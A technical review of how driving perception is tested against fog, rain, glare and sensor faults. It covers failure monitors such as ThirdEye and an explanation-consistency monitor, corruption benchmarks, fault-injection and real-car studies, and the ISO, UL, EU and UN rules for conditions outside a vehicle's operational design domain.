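These values can fluctuate sharply between almost identical images, so ThirdEye adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages the results. On a normal road, the resulting attention map is brightest along the edges of the lane. Shortly before a failure, more of the brightness tends to fall on the background.

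ThirdEye can reduce the map to a score in three ways: its average brightness, the average change in brightness since the previous frame, or the reconstruction error of an autoencoder fitted on normal maps. The first two ignore where the bright areas are. If brightness moved from the road to the trees without changing in total, the average brightness would stay the same, and the average change would be zero because the increases and decreases cancel out. The autoencoder is better suited to detecting such a shift.

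Stocco and colleagues fit the scores on normal driving only, and set the alarm threshold from normal scores to give a false-alarm rate the user will tolerate. Neither the score nor the threshold is therefore fitted on bad weather. But they compared several configurations, and picking the best one by its results in bad weather would be tuning on that weather.

The experiments tested ThirdEye in more than 70 simulations with over 350 failures. Weather or lighting caused some of the failures, and faults that the researchers had introduced into the driving model caused others. ThirdEye predicted up to 98% of the failures, up to three seconds ahead, an increase of 30% over SelfOracle. For faulty driving models, the increase averaged 85%, so the increase in bad weather was probably smaller than the overall 30%.

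A three-second warning gives a car braking at 6 metres per second squared enough time to stop from 50 km/h, which takes about 2.3 seconds, but not from 110 km/h, which takes about 5.1 seconds. Three seconds is the longest warning time in the main result, so many warnings may have given less time.

The comparison also favours catching failures over avoiding false alarms. Stocco and colleagues report an improvement of up to 49% in F3, a version of F1 that gives recall *R* more weight than precision *P*:

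F3 = 10*PR* / (9*P* + *R*).

A monitor with a recall of 90% and a precision of 50% has an F3 of 0.83. Swapping the two values lowers the F3 to 0.52. Favoring recall this heavily makes sense if a missed failure means a crash, but a driver might switch off a monitor whose alarms are wrong half the time.

According to *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024), Stocco and colleagues also stressed that such monitors need to keep learning. Regular refitting could reduce false alarms as normal conditions change. But once a monitor has learned from foggy drives, fog is no longer an unseen condition, so each update needs to be tested on a new set of held-out conditions.

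### When a driving model changes its explanation

Some newer driving models generate a short explanation of each decision, which a monitor can also check. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) studies Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model that plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds and explains the plan. In one example, the explanation for a clean image was that the car should keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. With strong noise added to the image, the explanation was that nothing needed attention and the car should keep its lane.

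Priyadershi and Frtunikj's monitor raises an alarm if the explanation for a damaged image differs by even one word from the one for the clean version. This strict rule has an advantage over a standard score for similarity of meaning, which can rate two explanations as close even when they call for different actions. The rule has no fitted parameters, but they chose it after comparing three ways of matching explanations on the same damaged images.

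The test used 1,996 recorded driving scenes with eight kinds of corruption. On the paper's measure, the planned path moved by an average of 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same and 21.8 metres when it changed. In the paper, a plan counts as unsafe if the path moves by more than 5 metres.

| Damage | Plans counted as unsafe | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
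| Noise, strength 10 | 18.8% | 21.3% | 4.1% | 82% | 0.873 |
| Noise, strength 30 | 48.5% | 39.9% | 11.3% | 83% | 0.744 |
| Noise, strength 50 | 61.0% | 37.6% | 18.9% | 84% | 0.717 |
| Noise, strength 70 | 70.6% | 36.7% | 27.1% | 85% | 0.681 |
| Darkening | 51.7% | 36.5% | 12.8% | 84% | 0.754 |
| Brightening | 34.7% | 27.2% | 10.2% | 79% | 0.813 |
| Light fog | 18.1% | 23.5% | 3.7% | 82% | 0.864 |
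| Heavy fog | 47.3% | 40.0% | 10.2% | 84% | 0.749 |

The monitor works best under the mildest noise and light fog. Under the strongest noise, it catches 63.3% of the unsafe plans, down from 78.7% under the mildest, and its false-alarm rate is more than six times as high. (The AUROC comes from a graded measure of how similar the words are, while the other rates come from the one-word rule.)

Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that under severe noise the model falls back on common phrases, so its explanation no longer reflects changes in the path. The miss rates don't fit this account very well. They rise sharply between noise strengths 10 and 30, then fall slightly as the noise gets stronger. The false-alarm rate, however, keeps rising, so more explanations change even though the path barely does.

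They also describe the alarms as reliable throughout, because precision never falls below 79%. But random alarms would have a precision of 70.6% under the strongest noise, where most plans count as unsafe, and only 18.8% under the mildest. The monitor's precision is 85% under the strongest noise and 82% under the mildest, so it improves on random alarms much more when the noise is mild.

### What "unsafe" means in this test

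Under Priyadershi and Frtunikj's formula, a planned path can reach the 5-metre limit with a gap of only about 0.6 metres at each point. The formula takes the square root of the sum of the squared gaps at all 64 points of the path, so a gap of the same size *d* at every point gives √(64*d*²) = 8*d*. Priyadershi and Frtunikj say that a 5-metre deviation could carry a car across several lanes, but their formula suggests a less serious error.

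The other results support this reading. On average, the paths planned from clean images were 2.00 metres from the path the car took, and those planned from damaged images were 2.10 metres from it, so the average gap between the two planned paths can be at most 4.10 metres. But the average deviation on the researchers' measure was about 10 metres, which makes sense only if the measure adds up the gaps along the path or uses only an especially distant part of it.

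The measure also compares the new plan with the old plan, not with the correct one. Darkening the images made 51.7% of the plans count as unsafe, yet the average distance from the real path rose by only 0.05 metres, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the plans must have changed without getting worse. The monitor's target is therefore a change in the model's output, rather than corruption or failure in the usual sense.

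Some of those changes may occur because the model picks words partly at random. The researchers reset the random number generator to the same seed for each image, so identical images give identical results. But slight noise in an image can change one word, which affects the words that follow and possibly the random numbers used to plan the path. The explanation and the path could then change together for a reason that has little to do with safety. Running the clean images several times with different seeds would show how often this happens.

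### Using it in a car

A car driving through fog has no clean version of the image, so it can't use this monitor as tested. Reading a single explanation wouldn't work instead, because the model's explanations sounded just as certain when the images were damaged. The model was also too slow, taking 8 to 15 seconds per image on a powerful data-centre processor, while its planned path covers only 6.4 seconds.

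Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose comparing explanations from successive frames. The monitor would raise an alarm if the explanation changed suddenly while the scene did not. This might detect a camera fault that appears abruptly, but explanations also have to change when the traffic does. In steady fog, the model could give the same wrong explanation frame after frame, and the monitor would raise no alarm.

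They also propose fitting a small classifier that predicts a large change of path from the explanation alone, using the study's pairs of clean and damaged images as examples. The classifier would not need a clean image in use, but the eight kinds of damage would become fitting data. Testing it on a held-out noise strength would not show how it handles rain, snow or a dirty lens, which would still be unseen. A better test would leave all the noise, all the fog or all the lighting changes out of the fitting data, and count an alarm as correct only if the planned path was worse than the one planned from the clean image.

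## How is driving perception tested against weather and sensor changes?

Researchers mostly test driving perception by adding artificial weather or sensor faults to recorded data, or by running the system in a simulator. These tests show that accuracy drops sharply in fog, in snow and when two sensors fail together, but they are weaker evidence of how a car will drive in real weather. In one experiment on a real car, some corruptions caused driving failures even though they had little effect on the model's output on recordings.

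### What weather and dirt do to sensors

Cameras record visible light. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and radar does the same with radio waves. Fog droplets scatter light strongly but barely affect car radar, because they are much smaller than its wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Raindrops are closer to that size, so heavy rain weakens radar more than fog does. But radar gives a much coarser picture than cameras or lidar, and cannot show lane markings or the colour of a traffic light.

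| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Distant objects lose contrast | Pulses weaken, and droplets near the sensor cause false points | Little effect |
| Rain | Drops on the lens distort the image, and wet roads reflect lights | Distant points disappear | Weaker signal and stray echoes in heavy rain |
| Snow | Flakes hide objects, and lying snow covers markings | Flakes cause false points | Wet snow on the cover can block the signal |
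| Low sun | Glare saturates part of the image | Background noise and false points | No effect |
| Dirt | Part of the view is blurred or missing | Part of the view is missing | Thick, wet mud weakens the signal |

A simple formula describes what fog does to a camera image:

*I* = *J* exp(−β*d*) + *A*(1 − exp(−β*d*)).

Here *J* is the brightness an object would have in clear air, *A* is the brightness of the fog itself, *d* is the distance to the object and β measures how dense the fog is. The first term is the light from the object that still reaches the camera. The second is daylight that the fog scatters towards the camera. As *d* grows, every object's brightness approaches *A*.

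Meteorologists usually define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility. At a visibility of 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre, and an object 50 metres away keeps exp(−1.5), or 22%, of its contrast. Suppose a pedestrian has a brightness of 50, the wall behind has 100, and the fog has 200. At 50 metres the camera records about 167 for the pedestrian and 178 for the wall, so the difference between them shrinks from 50 to 11.

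A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice. If β is about the same for the laser, only exp(−3), or 5%, of the pulse's energy survives the round trip to an object 50 metres away, on top of the normal loss with distance. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, use a shortcut that keeps each lidar point with probability

*P* = exp(−α*d*),

where α sets the severity. They also add false points near the sensor to imitate reflections from droplets. The formula deletes points by distance alone, whereas real fog would hide a dark coat well before a reflective road sign.

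The camera formula also simplifies by assuming that the fog is equally dense everywhere and evenly lit by daylight. At night, a car's headlights light up the fog in front of it, so *A* varies across the image.

### Kinds of test

| Test | Main strength | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial corruption of recordings | The same scene with and without damage, with known correct answers | Effects the software leaves out, and how the car's reaction changes what it sees next |
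| Simulation | Dangerous situations in closed loop | Realistic weather and sensor behaviour |
| Artificial corruption on a real car | Real steering, braking and timing | Real weather |
| Fog or rain chamber | Real droplets, real sensors and a measured visibility | Long distances, traffic and wind |
| Recordings in real weather | Real effects in real traffic | Rare conditions, and a clean version of the same scene |
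| Fleet driving | The complete system in everyday use | Weather in which the operator suspends service |

A fog chamber can repeat the same fog with and without a pedestrian, but a 30-metre chamber cannot be used to test perception at 100 metres. Road recordings include those longer distances, but the people who label them may not be able to see a distant pedestrian either.

Fleet driving can reveal corruptions that nobody listed, but it takes a long time. If a car fails on average once per 1,000 hours in dense fog, a fleet that has driven 500 hours in such fog still has about a 61% chance of having had no failure. Operators report their own mileage totals, and a total for "fog" or "rain" means little without the visibility, the number of times a safety driver took over, and the conditions in which the operator kept the cars off the road.

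### Results on artificially corrupted recordings

*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested models that combine cameras and lidar by applying 16 corruptions at three severities to nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Only two of the corruptions are weather (fog and snow). The others include lost camera images, missing lidar beams, blur and misaligned sensors, and six combine a camera failure with a separate lidar failure.

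Six object detectors retained 55% to 67% of their clean score on average. Is-Fusion, the best detector on clean data, retained 62%, while CMT, which scored slightly lower on clean data, retained 67%. Losing camera images alone did little harm, even when five of the car's six cameras were missing, because the lidar could compensate. Losing many lidar readings alone was also fairly harmless. Both faults together reduced accuracy substantially, which a benchmark that tests one fault at a time would not have shown.

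Fog had little effect at the first two severities but a large one at the third. A likely reason is how the fog formula reduces contrast. The three severities correspond to visibilities of 300, 150 and 50 metres, at which an object 50 metres away keeps 61%, 37% and 5% of its contrast. Contrast therefore falls by a factor of about 1.6 between the first two severities and about 7 between the last two, although the severity numbers are evenly spaced.

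Liu and colleagues also tested four models that draw a map of lanes and road edges. Snow reduced their accuracy to between 19 and 24 points, from 62 to 74 on clean data. Across all corruptions, the ranking of these models depends on how one measures robustness. Multiplying the clean accuracy by the share retained gives the average accuracy under corruption:

| Map model | Clean accuracy | Share retained | Average accuracy under corruption |
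|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 62.5 | 55.9% | 34.9 |
| GeMap | 66.5 | 55.3% | 36.7 |
| MBFusion | 66.1 | 50.8% | 33.6 |
| HIMap | 74.3 | 50.3% | 37.4 |

HIMap retains the smallest share of its accuracy but is still the most accurate on corrupted data. A car's safety depends on the accuracy that remains, so the last column matters more than the share retained.

A loss of accuracy does not show whether the car would hit anything, so *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a planned path would lead to a collision. The tested models plan the car's path for the next three seconds from corrupted nuScenes recordings. The table gives the collision rates in per cent, averaged over three severities of corruption.

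| Model | Clean | Darkness | Fog | Rain | Snow | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| VAD | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| DriveVLM | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| RoboDriveVLM | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

In fog, UniAD's average path error rose by only 23%, from 0.66 to 0.81 metres, while its collision rate more than quadrupled. Under motion blur, the collision rate increased ninefold. The clean rate of 0.13% amounts to only seven or eight of fewer than 6,000 frames, so a few more collisions on clean data would have made that ratio much smaller.

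OpenEMMA appears unaffected by every corruption, but it has the highest collision rate on clean data. Liao and colleagues attribute its stability to this high starting point. It may also be stable because it receives the car's speed and curvature over the previous five seconds, and a planner that continued this past motion without using camera images would score the same in any weather.

The planner in *GraphWorld* (2026) had average collision rates of 0.16% to 0.17% under artificial snow, rain and fog, compared with 0.30% to 0.36% for the baseline, SparseDrive. GraphWorld's rate on clean data was 0.08%, so the artificial weather roughly doubled it. These tests are all open-loop, so the car cannot recover from a small error or make it worse.

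### A simulated stop sign and the limits of operation

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked whether a car would recognise a stop sign early enough to stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, used the driving simulator CARLA and five general-purpose object detectors. A scenario passes if the detectors' average confidence reaches 0.75 before the car is too close to stop, and then stays there. The stopping distance in metres is

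*s r*/3.6 + *s*²/(250 *f*),

where *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction of the road. At 30 miles per hour with a one-second reaction time, the result is about 26 metres on dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75) and 51 metres on a very slippery wet road (*f* = 0.25).

The first set of tests varied cloud, rain, fog and two sun angles at three levels each, and obstruction at four, giving 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Vassilev and colleagues report that many passed. Of the weather settings, fog and a low sun, including night, did the most harm.

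Some of the failures occurred in clear weather. With a parked ambulance covering part of the sign on a clear day, the average confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance and reached 0.75 only within about 13.5 metres. In rain at night with the same obstruction, it rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the car got closer, and passed 0.75 at about 12.5 metres. A drop like this could make a car stop braking after it had started.

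Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road distance in every scenario, including the rainy ones. A detector that recognises the sign at 30 metres would therefore pass in heavy rain, even though a car on the slippery road in their example would need 51 metres.

The study also exposes a weakness in monitors that measure disagreement between models. When all five detectors missed the sign, they agreed, so the spread in their confidence was small. This also happened in a test with a real car at 25 miles per hour, where a person stood partly in front of the sign. At the stopping distance of 19 metres, all the detectors had near-zero confidence.

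Vassilev and colleagues treat the real drives as qualitative support for the simulation, but the two drives they describe tested only obstruction and so don't support the fog or rain results. They acknowledge that CARLA's weather is simplified and that its camera images stay sharp at high speed. The detectors were also trained on general photographs, and a network trained for driving might recognise the sign sooner.

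Results of this kind can help set a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to operate, such as a maximum speed, certain types of road and a minimum visibility. Suppose a detector needs at least a third of an object's normal contrast. The fog formula then gives a minimum visibility of about 70 metres for an object at the dry stopping distance of 26 metres. The longer stopping distance on the slippery road raises the minimum to about 140 metres. A rule that only excludes "dense fog" would not account for this difference. CARLA's fog setting is a percentage rather than a visibility in metres, so the study's results can't be converted directly into such a limit.

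The car must also notice when it is leaving its operational design domain. A rain sensor or a weather report can help, but neither measures how well the perception model is working. For example, mud on the lens can make a camera useless in weather well within the permitted range.

### Injecting faults after perception

Fault injection means deliberately introducing an error to see how the rest of the system responds. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) introduces errors where perception passes its results to the part of the system that controls the car. The method doesn't require knowing what caused an error. Fog, mud and a software fault can all make a vehicle disappear from the list of detected objects, so the same test covers all three.

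The simulated car had to cross a street on which five other cars, travelling at up to 54 km/h, had right of way. A simple controller looked for a gap in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to reach it. Nascimento and colleagues ran 8,695 simulations without an injected fault and 9,661 with a fault-injection module switched on. The module could delete a car, add one that did not exist, hide a section of the view, move the detected cars or delay the information by about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds.

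| Injected fault | Odds of a collision compared with no injection |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 times |
| Blind region | 4.9 times |
| Rotated positions | 2.5 times |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 times |
| Delay | 1.8 times |
| Wrong distances | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

Across all faults, the odds were 3.1 times as high with fault injection as without it. This probably understates the danger of a fault that is present. In half of the test conditions, the software either activated the fault for the whole run or not at all. The probability of activation was 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, so on average about 82% of these runs had no fault but still counted as runs with injection.

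The study's other measure, the smallest distance to another car, is harder to interpret. It fell from 8.6 to 7.0 metres when fault injection was switched on, but raising the probability of a fault barely changed it further. If the faults caused the drop, a 50% chance of a fault should have reduced the distance much more than a 1% chance. Something else may have differed between the runs with and without injection. The collision result is more convincing because collisions changed clearly with the probability of a fault.

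The ranking suggests that a failure monitor should give missed vehicles more attention than small position errors, at least at a crossing like this one. But fault injection does not measure how often each error occurs in fog or rain. The injected faults also did not depend on the scene, whereas real fog tends to hide the most distant vehicles first and keeps them hidden across frames.

### Do errors on recordings predict failures on the road?

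Lambertenghi and colleagues collected 72 corruptions of camera and lidar data and applied them to a two-minute recording. They then used the ones that ran fast enough to corrupt the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove itself along a street with parked cars at 20 km/h. They tested two driving systems, one that turned camera images directly into steering commands and one that used lidar to detect obstacles and plan a path.

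The camera system was tested on the recording by measuring how much each corruption changed the steering. Road tests began at severity 5 and moved to lower severities only after a failure.

| Camera corruption | Average squared steering error on the recording | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Failed at severities 2 to 5 |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | Failed at severities 3 to 5 |
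| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed the route at severity 5 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 0.23 | Failed at severities 3 to 5 |
| Snow | 0.21 | Completed the route at severity 5 |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | Collision at severity 5 |

The four corruptions with the largest errors on the recording all caused failures on the road. Among the others, the size of the error was a poor guide to which were safe. Frosted-glass blur changed the steering far less than raindrops did, yet of the two, only the blur made the car fail. This may be because small errors in the same direction can accumulate as the car drives, while larger errors in alternating directions may cancel out.

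The lidar results had a similar mismatch. Randomly thinning the lidar points removed about a quarter of the detections on the recording, but the car completed its route. Adding uniform noise removed only about 6%, but in one run the car crashed a tenth of the way along the route. During the road tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that parked cars briefly vanished from the detections and reappeared between frames. A planner has to react to this flicker, which an average detection rate doesn't show.

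The 119 road runs included roughly one for each combination of corruption and severity, so chance may explain some of the individual results. Chance is unlikely to explain all the mismatches, because they occurred with both driving systems. The runs also took place on a short street at low speed.

Speed limited which corruptions could go on the road at all. Software had 33 milliseconds to corrupt each camera image, and the camera fog took 288, so the car never drove in artificial camera fog. For lidar, the researchers had three versions of fog:

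| Version of lidar fog | Detections retained on the recording | Time per scan |
|---|---|---|
| Physical model from one benchmark | 95% | 569 ms |
| Version from a second benchmark | 88% | 440 ms |
| Fast approximation | 77% | 2 ms |

Only the fast approximation met the 200-millisecond limit for lidar, and it led to a collision at all three severities. It was also the harshest of the three versions on the recording, so a slower but milder one might not have caused those collisions. Four versions of lidar snow differed even more, leaving between 35% and 96% of detections. Severity levels may not match across versions, so a result labelled "fog, severity 3" can depend as much on the software as on the fog.

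### Does artificial weather match real weather?

Running a corruption on a real car solves the problem of open-loop testing, but the weather is still artificial. Few studies compare the same models in both artificial and real weather. In the comparison by Agnihotri and colleagues described earlier, accuracy in artificial weather correlated well with accuracy in real weather for snow but poorly for fog. The high correlation for snow shows only that models that do better in artificial snow tend to do better in real snow. The correlation would be the same if every model lost twice as much accuracy in real snow.

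The way many benchmarks simulate fog may explain part of the gap. ImageNet-C lays a cloudy texture over the whole photograph without accounting for distance, so a nearby car can lose as much contrast as a distant one. A fog formula that uses distance avoids this error, but it needs an accurate distance for every pixel. Neither method adds the other effects of real bad weather, such as wet roads, slower traffic and cars with their lights on.

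Artificial corruption can make a monitor look better or worse than it is. For example, the monitors that Keser and colleagues tested on driving images detected artificial rain more easily than real rain.

Perception performance is hard to measure on real recordings because correct labels are scarce, so some researchers use a large model's output as the correct answer. Roy, Aggarwal and Yin (2026), in *Belief-Space Perception Routing under Coupled Sensor Faults and Compute Contention*, checked this practice on 500 frames recorded in rain. They calculated F1 scores for four versions of an object detector, first against the output of the largest version and then against independent labels derived from radar.

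Scored against the largest version's output, the four detector versions ranged from 0.73 to 1.00, with the 1.00 coming from comparing the largest version with itself. Scored against independent radar labels, all four fell between 0.19 and 0.22, and their order changed. These scores were low partly because the radar labels were coarse. But scoring against the largest version's output cannot reveal failures the models share, because a smaller version is not penalized for missing a car in the rain that the largest version also misses.

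Newer datasets use recordings of real weather instead of simulating it. *ObsDriveBench* (2026), for example, tests how well models that combine images and language understand driving scenes recorded in adverse weather. Such datasets avoid the errors of artificial fog, but they can include only weather that someone has recorded.

### When the list becomes the target

When a list of corruptions is published, any developer can train a model on them, choose the version that handles them best, or adjust the model during the test. The score then rises, but the model may be no better prepared for a corruption that is not on the list.

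In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao and colleagues let their planner update itself on 32 samples from the test data, without using correct answers, before measuring its final version. Its collision rate fell from 0.25% to 0.19% in darkness and from 0.17% to 0.14% in fog. The method could be useful because a car might be able to adapt in the same way after driving into fog. But the lower rates describe a planner that has already adapted to the corruption, and the first seconds in fog, before it adapts, may be the most dangerous.

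Training on artificial corruptions can also help in real conditions. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained their camera system on a mix of clean and corrupted images, then drove it with real mud on the windscreen, raindrops, glare, wet roads and heavy cloud. They report that the retraining made the system more robust without harming normal driving. The training corruptions already included artificial raindrops, glare and splatter, so the experiment suggests that artificial corruptions can prepare a model for their real versions. It is much weaker evidence about corruptions the model was not trained on.

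Every robustness method that Mintun and colleagues tested on image classifiers did worse on their new corruptions than on ImageNet-C, so testing on a fixed list of corruptions can overstate robustness.

The reporting in *GraphWorld* is also selective. Its benchmark has 27 corruption types, but the weather comparison covers only snow, rain and fog. These are sensible choices for a car, but they are also the conditions a developer is most likely to have prepared for.

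A benchmark can stay useful for longer if its organisers keep some corruption types secret and replace them once they become public. They could also use different software for training and testing. The three versions of lidar fog would work well for this, because a model that has learned only the quirks of one version should do worse on the other two. Since this would test only fog, the benchmark would also need tests on corruption types left out of training entirely and on recordings from real bad weather.

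## What do safety standards and vehicle rules require for conditions nobody listed?

Safety standards require a car maker to search for dangerous conditions that its engineers have not listed, and to argue that the risk from any it has missed is acceptably low. European Union law also requires a fully automated vehicle to detect when it is leaving its operational design domain and to come to a safe stop. But neither the standards nor the rules set a maximum miss rate for a failure monitor on an unseen corruption. Test driving alone can hardly prove that unlisted dangerous conditions are rare enough.

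### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

The main standard for this problem is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, whose current edition dates from 2022. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when the sun blinds a working camera, while the older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions such as a broken camera. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces the hazards in ISO 21448 to functional insufficiencies, which are either incomplete requirements or technical limits of the system. Fog, glare and dirt on a lens can all be triggering conditions, meaning circumstances in which an insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour.

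The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low sun on a dry road, where the car passes its tests | Low sun on a wet road, where the camera model misses pedestrians |
| Unknown | An odd reflection that has no effect on the car | A reflection that no engineer has thought of and that the model takes for a green light |

Engineers try to discover unknown scenarios, then improve the system until the unsafe ones become safe. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Discovering a thousand harmless scenarios therefore makes nobody safer, and one common unsafe scenario can pose more risk than a thousand rare ones.

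The maker evaluates the risk of known scenarios directly but cannot do this for unknown ones, so the standard calls for statistical evidence that their risk is low. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard gives no figures for such things as the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. The standard instead suggests 16 methods of evaluating the remaining risk, so two makers could both follow it and accept quite different risks. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) also finds two possible readings of the standard's term "hazardous event", which is a problem for a maker that has to count such events per hour.

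### Low sun on a wet road

The U.S. Department of Transportation applied an earlier version of the standard to an automated motorway system, listing hazards, triggering events and countermeasures for lane changes and lane centring. Suppose a maker does the same for a driverless taxi with a top speed of 50 km/h. The hazard is that the taxi fails to brake for a pedestrian. The maker first sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, such as a maximum number of fatal collisions per hour. Its engineers then look for insufficiencies and their triggers. They know that glare saturates camera images and that a wet road reflects sunlight, so they list low sun on a wet road as a trigger.

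They also need to know how often the taxi will meet this condition. If the sun is low during 5% of driving hours and the road is wet during 10%, multiplying the two gives 0.5%, but only if low sun and wet roads are independent. Rain clouds usually hide the sun, so the true share may be closer to 0.2%. But low sun often coincides with rush hour, when more pedestrians cross. ISO 21448 requires makers that rely on such exposure figures to account for this kind of dependence.

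Suppose tests show that, in glare, the camera model recognises pedestrians only within 30 metres. The taxi needs about 54 metres to stop from 50 km/h on a very slippery wet road, according to the stopping-distance formula that Vassilev and colleagues used for their simulated stop sign. To stop within 30 metres, it would have to slow to about 35 km/h. The maker could also add radar, or exclude low sun from the operational design domain. Both slowing down and excluding low sun depend on detecting the glare, so the taxi needs a monitor for it. Excluding low sun would also take the taxis off the road on many bright mornings. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the aim as shrinking the unsafe area while keeping the system reasonably available.

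After the changes, the maker tests the taxi with different sun heights, amounts of water and kinds of clothing. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes turning triggering conditions into concrete tests like these, with pass and fail criteria based on how the vehicle behaves. If the taxi stops in time in every test, low sun on a wet road becomes a known safe scenario.

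The maker looks for unknown scenarios by driving ordinary routes without choosing the conditions. This search continues after release. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that field monitoring includes checking whether the maker's earlier estimate of the remaining risk was accurate.

The process works well here because the engineers thought of low sun at the start. Otherwise, they would have had to discover it on the ordinary routes. Low sun occurs during 0.2% of driving time, so 1,000 hours of testing would include about two hours of it.

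### Data coverage and the safety case

ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, extends this process to machine-learned components. A maker derives safety requirements for the component from those for the whole vehicle, and treats each dataset as a product with its own requirements, design, checks and maintenance. For the taxi, a dataset requirement might call for images from many separate drives of pedestrians on wet roads with the sun close to the camera's line of sight. The specification also covers measures during operation, including monitoring the component and collecting data in the field.

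This makes gaps in the data easier to find, but only for properties that somebody chose to record. If the dataset's labels include rain and time of day but not the direction of the sun, a count of wet roads and early mornings could look complete even if the dataset has no images of the dangerous combination. Collecting more data on the listed conditions would not reveal the omission.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is organised around a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. The maker has to consider long lists of hazards and pitfalls, including gaps in training data and departures from the operational design domain, but the standard sets no pass mark for driving performance. Someone independent of the developers has to assess the safety case.

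UL 4600 is distinctive in using safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Suppose the taxi's safety case includes the claim that its monitor misses at most 10% of the camera model's failures to see a pedestrian. The maker could count the pedestrians that the lidar detected but the camera model missed without the monitor flagging the failure. Too many of them would disprove the claim, even if the taxi never hit anyone. The count would omit any pedestrian that both the lidar and the camera model missed.

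Compliance with ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract demands it.

### The rules in late 2026

The EU has the most detailed requirements for vehicles leaving their operational design domain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* applies to fully automated vehicles in defined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. The manufacturer sets the limits of the domain, and the vehicle must recognise them, anticipate when it is about to cross them and respond when a condition no longer holds. The conditions it must recognise include rain, snow, fog, time of day, light intensity and lane markings.

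At the boundary, the vehicle must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. It slows to a standstill in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s², and signals its intention to passengers and other road users. It may drive on only after an operator or its own checks have confirmed that the cause is gone.

The listed conditions could miss low sun on a wet road. After a shower, the rain has stopped, the light is strong and the lane markings are still there, but reflections may blind the camera. The list is not exhaustive, and elsewhere the regulation gives low sunlight glaring into cameras as an example of a critical scenario, but the manufacturer has to connect that example to the list. Separately, the vehicle must evaluate its ability to perform the whole driving task, which is the closest requirement to a failure monitor. This requirement appears among the rules for malfunctions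 and does not specify how accurate the evaluation must be.

The regulation does set numerical requirements for some sudden manoeuvres. When another road user cuts in, a vehicle with belted passengers must avoid any collision that braking at 6 m/s² would prevent, whatever the weather. On the very slippery road in the taxi example, the tyres allow braking at only about 2.5 m/s². The maker would have to find another way to avoid the collision or keep the taxi off such roads, and the taxi can stay off them only if it can recognise them.

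In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for automated valet parking, to prepare for approving such systems in unlimited numbers. Other fully automated vehicles remain limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year under the EU's small-series scheme. The new rules make a small allowance for false alarms. If a brief positioning error makes a parking car appear to have left its operating domain, the car may continue once it has confirmed its position.

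The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted requirements for automated driving on 24 June 2026, but the resulting UN regulation is not yet in force. The forum adopted the same requirements under two international agreements. The text for the 1958 agreement, under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals, is draft UN Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July. They have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. The text for the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition, is Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

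The UN text relies less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). The law firm Sidley explains that the draft global text requires manufacturers to describe the operational design domain, including weather and lighting. The vehicle must detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its driving. Regulation No. 185 also contains fallback requirements, which delegates amended shortly before the vote.

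UN Regulation No. 157, a narrower rule, has been in force since 2021 and applies in many countries. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a driver stands ready to take over. These systems must have a strategy for detecting conditions that shorten the sensors' range and compensating for them, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver.

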